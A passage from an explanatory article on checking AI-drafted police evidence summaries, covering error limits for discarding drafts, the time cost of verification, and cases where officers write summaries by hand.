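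| Limit | Typical draft discarded (5% of claims wrong) | Bad draft discarded (20% of claims wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Three errors | 10% of the time | 85% of the time |
| Four errors | 2% of the time | 68% of the time |

The lower limit rejects more of the bad drafts, but also one typical draft in ten. It probably suits a force that could easily write the summary by hand. These figures assume that errors are unrelated. If all four errors come from one cause, such as the tool confusing two phones, the investigator can correct the cause and generate a new draft, which then needs a complete review.

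Otherwise the investigator should write the summary by hand rather than keep generating drafts until one passes. Under the four-error limit, a bad draft has about a one-in-three chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of three bad drafts passes is about 69%.

Reviewers should consider how serious the errors are as well as how many there are. If they find even one fabrication about a named person, they should check the 12 claims they had skipped, which takes another 18 minutes. In the West Midlands report, the false West Ham match was one of eight errors.

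The force should count discarded drafts because they also provide evidence about the tool. Forensic Focus recommends that an agency pause a tool when testing exposes material errors, tell its lawyers, fix the problem and only then resume using it. It gives no figure for how many errors justify a pause.

### Is the checking worth the time?

In his Police Professional article, Thorne acknowledges that independently checking every significant claim uses up some of the time AI saves. He considers the checks worth that time because somebody has to be able to explain where the evidence came from and why a court should trust it.

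In the warehouse case, the checks use up nearly all the time the model's draft saves. Without it, an officer could run the same search, read the 300 returned messages in half an hour and write the summary in an hour. Recording the search, sampling the unreturned messages, doing the second check and saving the file would still take 85 minutes. The total would be 175 minutes, five more than with the draft. If better source links cut each check to 30 seconds, the draft would save about half an hour.

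Even that comparison is too favourable to the draft, because the officer who writes by hand has read all 300 returned messages, while the reviewer has read only those behind the checked claims and those from the night of the theft. The summary could omit a relevant message from the previous week without the reviewer knowing. Reading the remaining returned messages could take most of another half hour, which would make using the draft slower than writing by hand. A list of facts missing from the summary, as in the prototype by Farzi and colleagues, might shorten this work.

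Using a model to search the messages is much easier to justify than using it to write the summary. Reading all 12,000 messages would take 20 hours, and few forces would spend that long on stolen stock. Without the tool, an officer would probably try a few keywords or look only at Gary's most recent conversations. An imperfect search could still find the message about the lad from the gym, which nobody would otherwise have read. This is a good answer to the objection about officers' time, but it justifies only the search, because a force can use a model to find messages and still have an officer write the summary.

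Writing the summary by hand is still better when there is little to read. If the case involved only 40 messages, an officer could read them all in four minutes, and a model's summary would add a document to check without saving any reading.

It is also better when the officer's own account is the evidence. A report on the use of force has to explain what the officer saw and why they acted, and a fluent draft may change how they remember it. Axon is also cautious about serious cases, and turns Draft One off by default for felonies and for incidents that led to an arrest, although departments can turn it on.

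Applications for warrants and recommendations on charges belong in the same group. Forensic Focus advises agencies to prohibit AI from writing statements of probable cause, charging recommendations and narratives, because these call for an investigator's judgement. Reviewers also can't save time by checking only some of the claims, because almost every claim in such a document is serious. The most important sentence is usually an inference, which is the hardest kind of claim to check against a single message.

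Finally, nobody should approve a model's draft if they can't open the source record, because most steps of the procedure would then be impossible.
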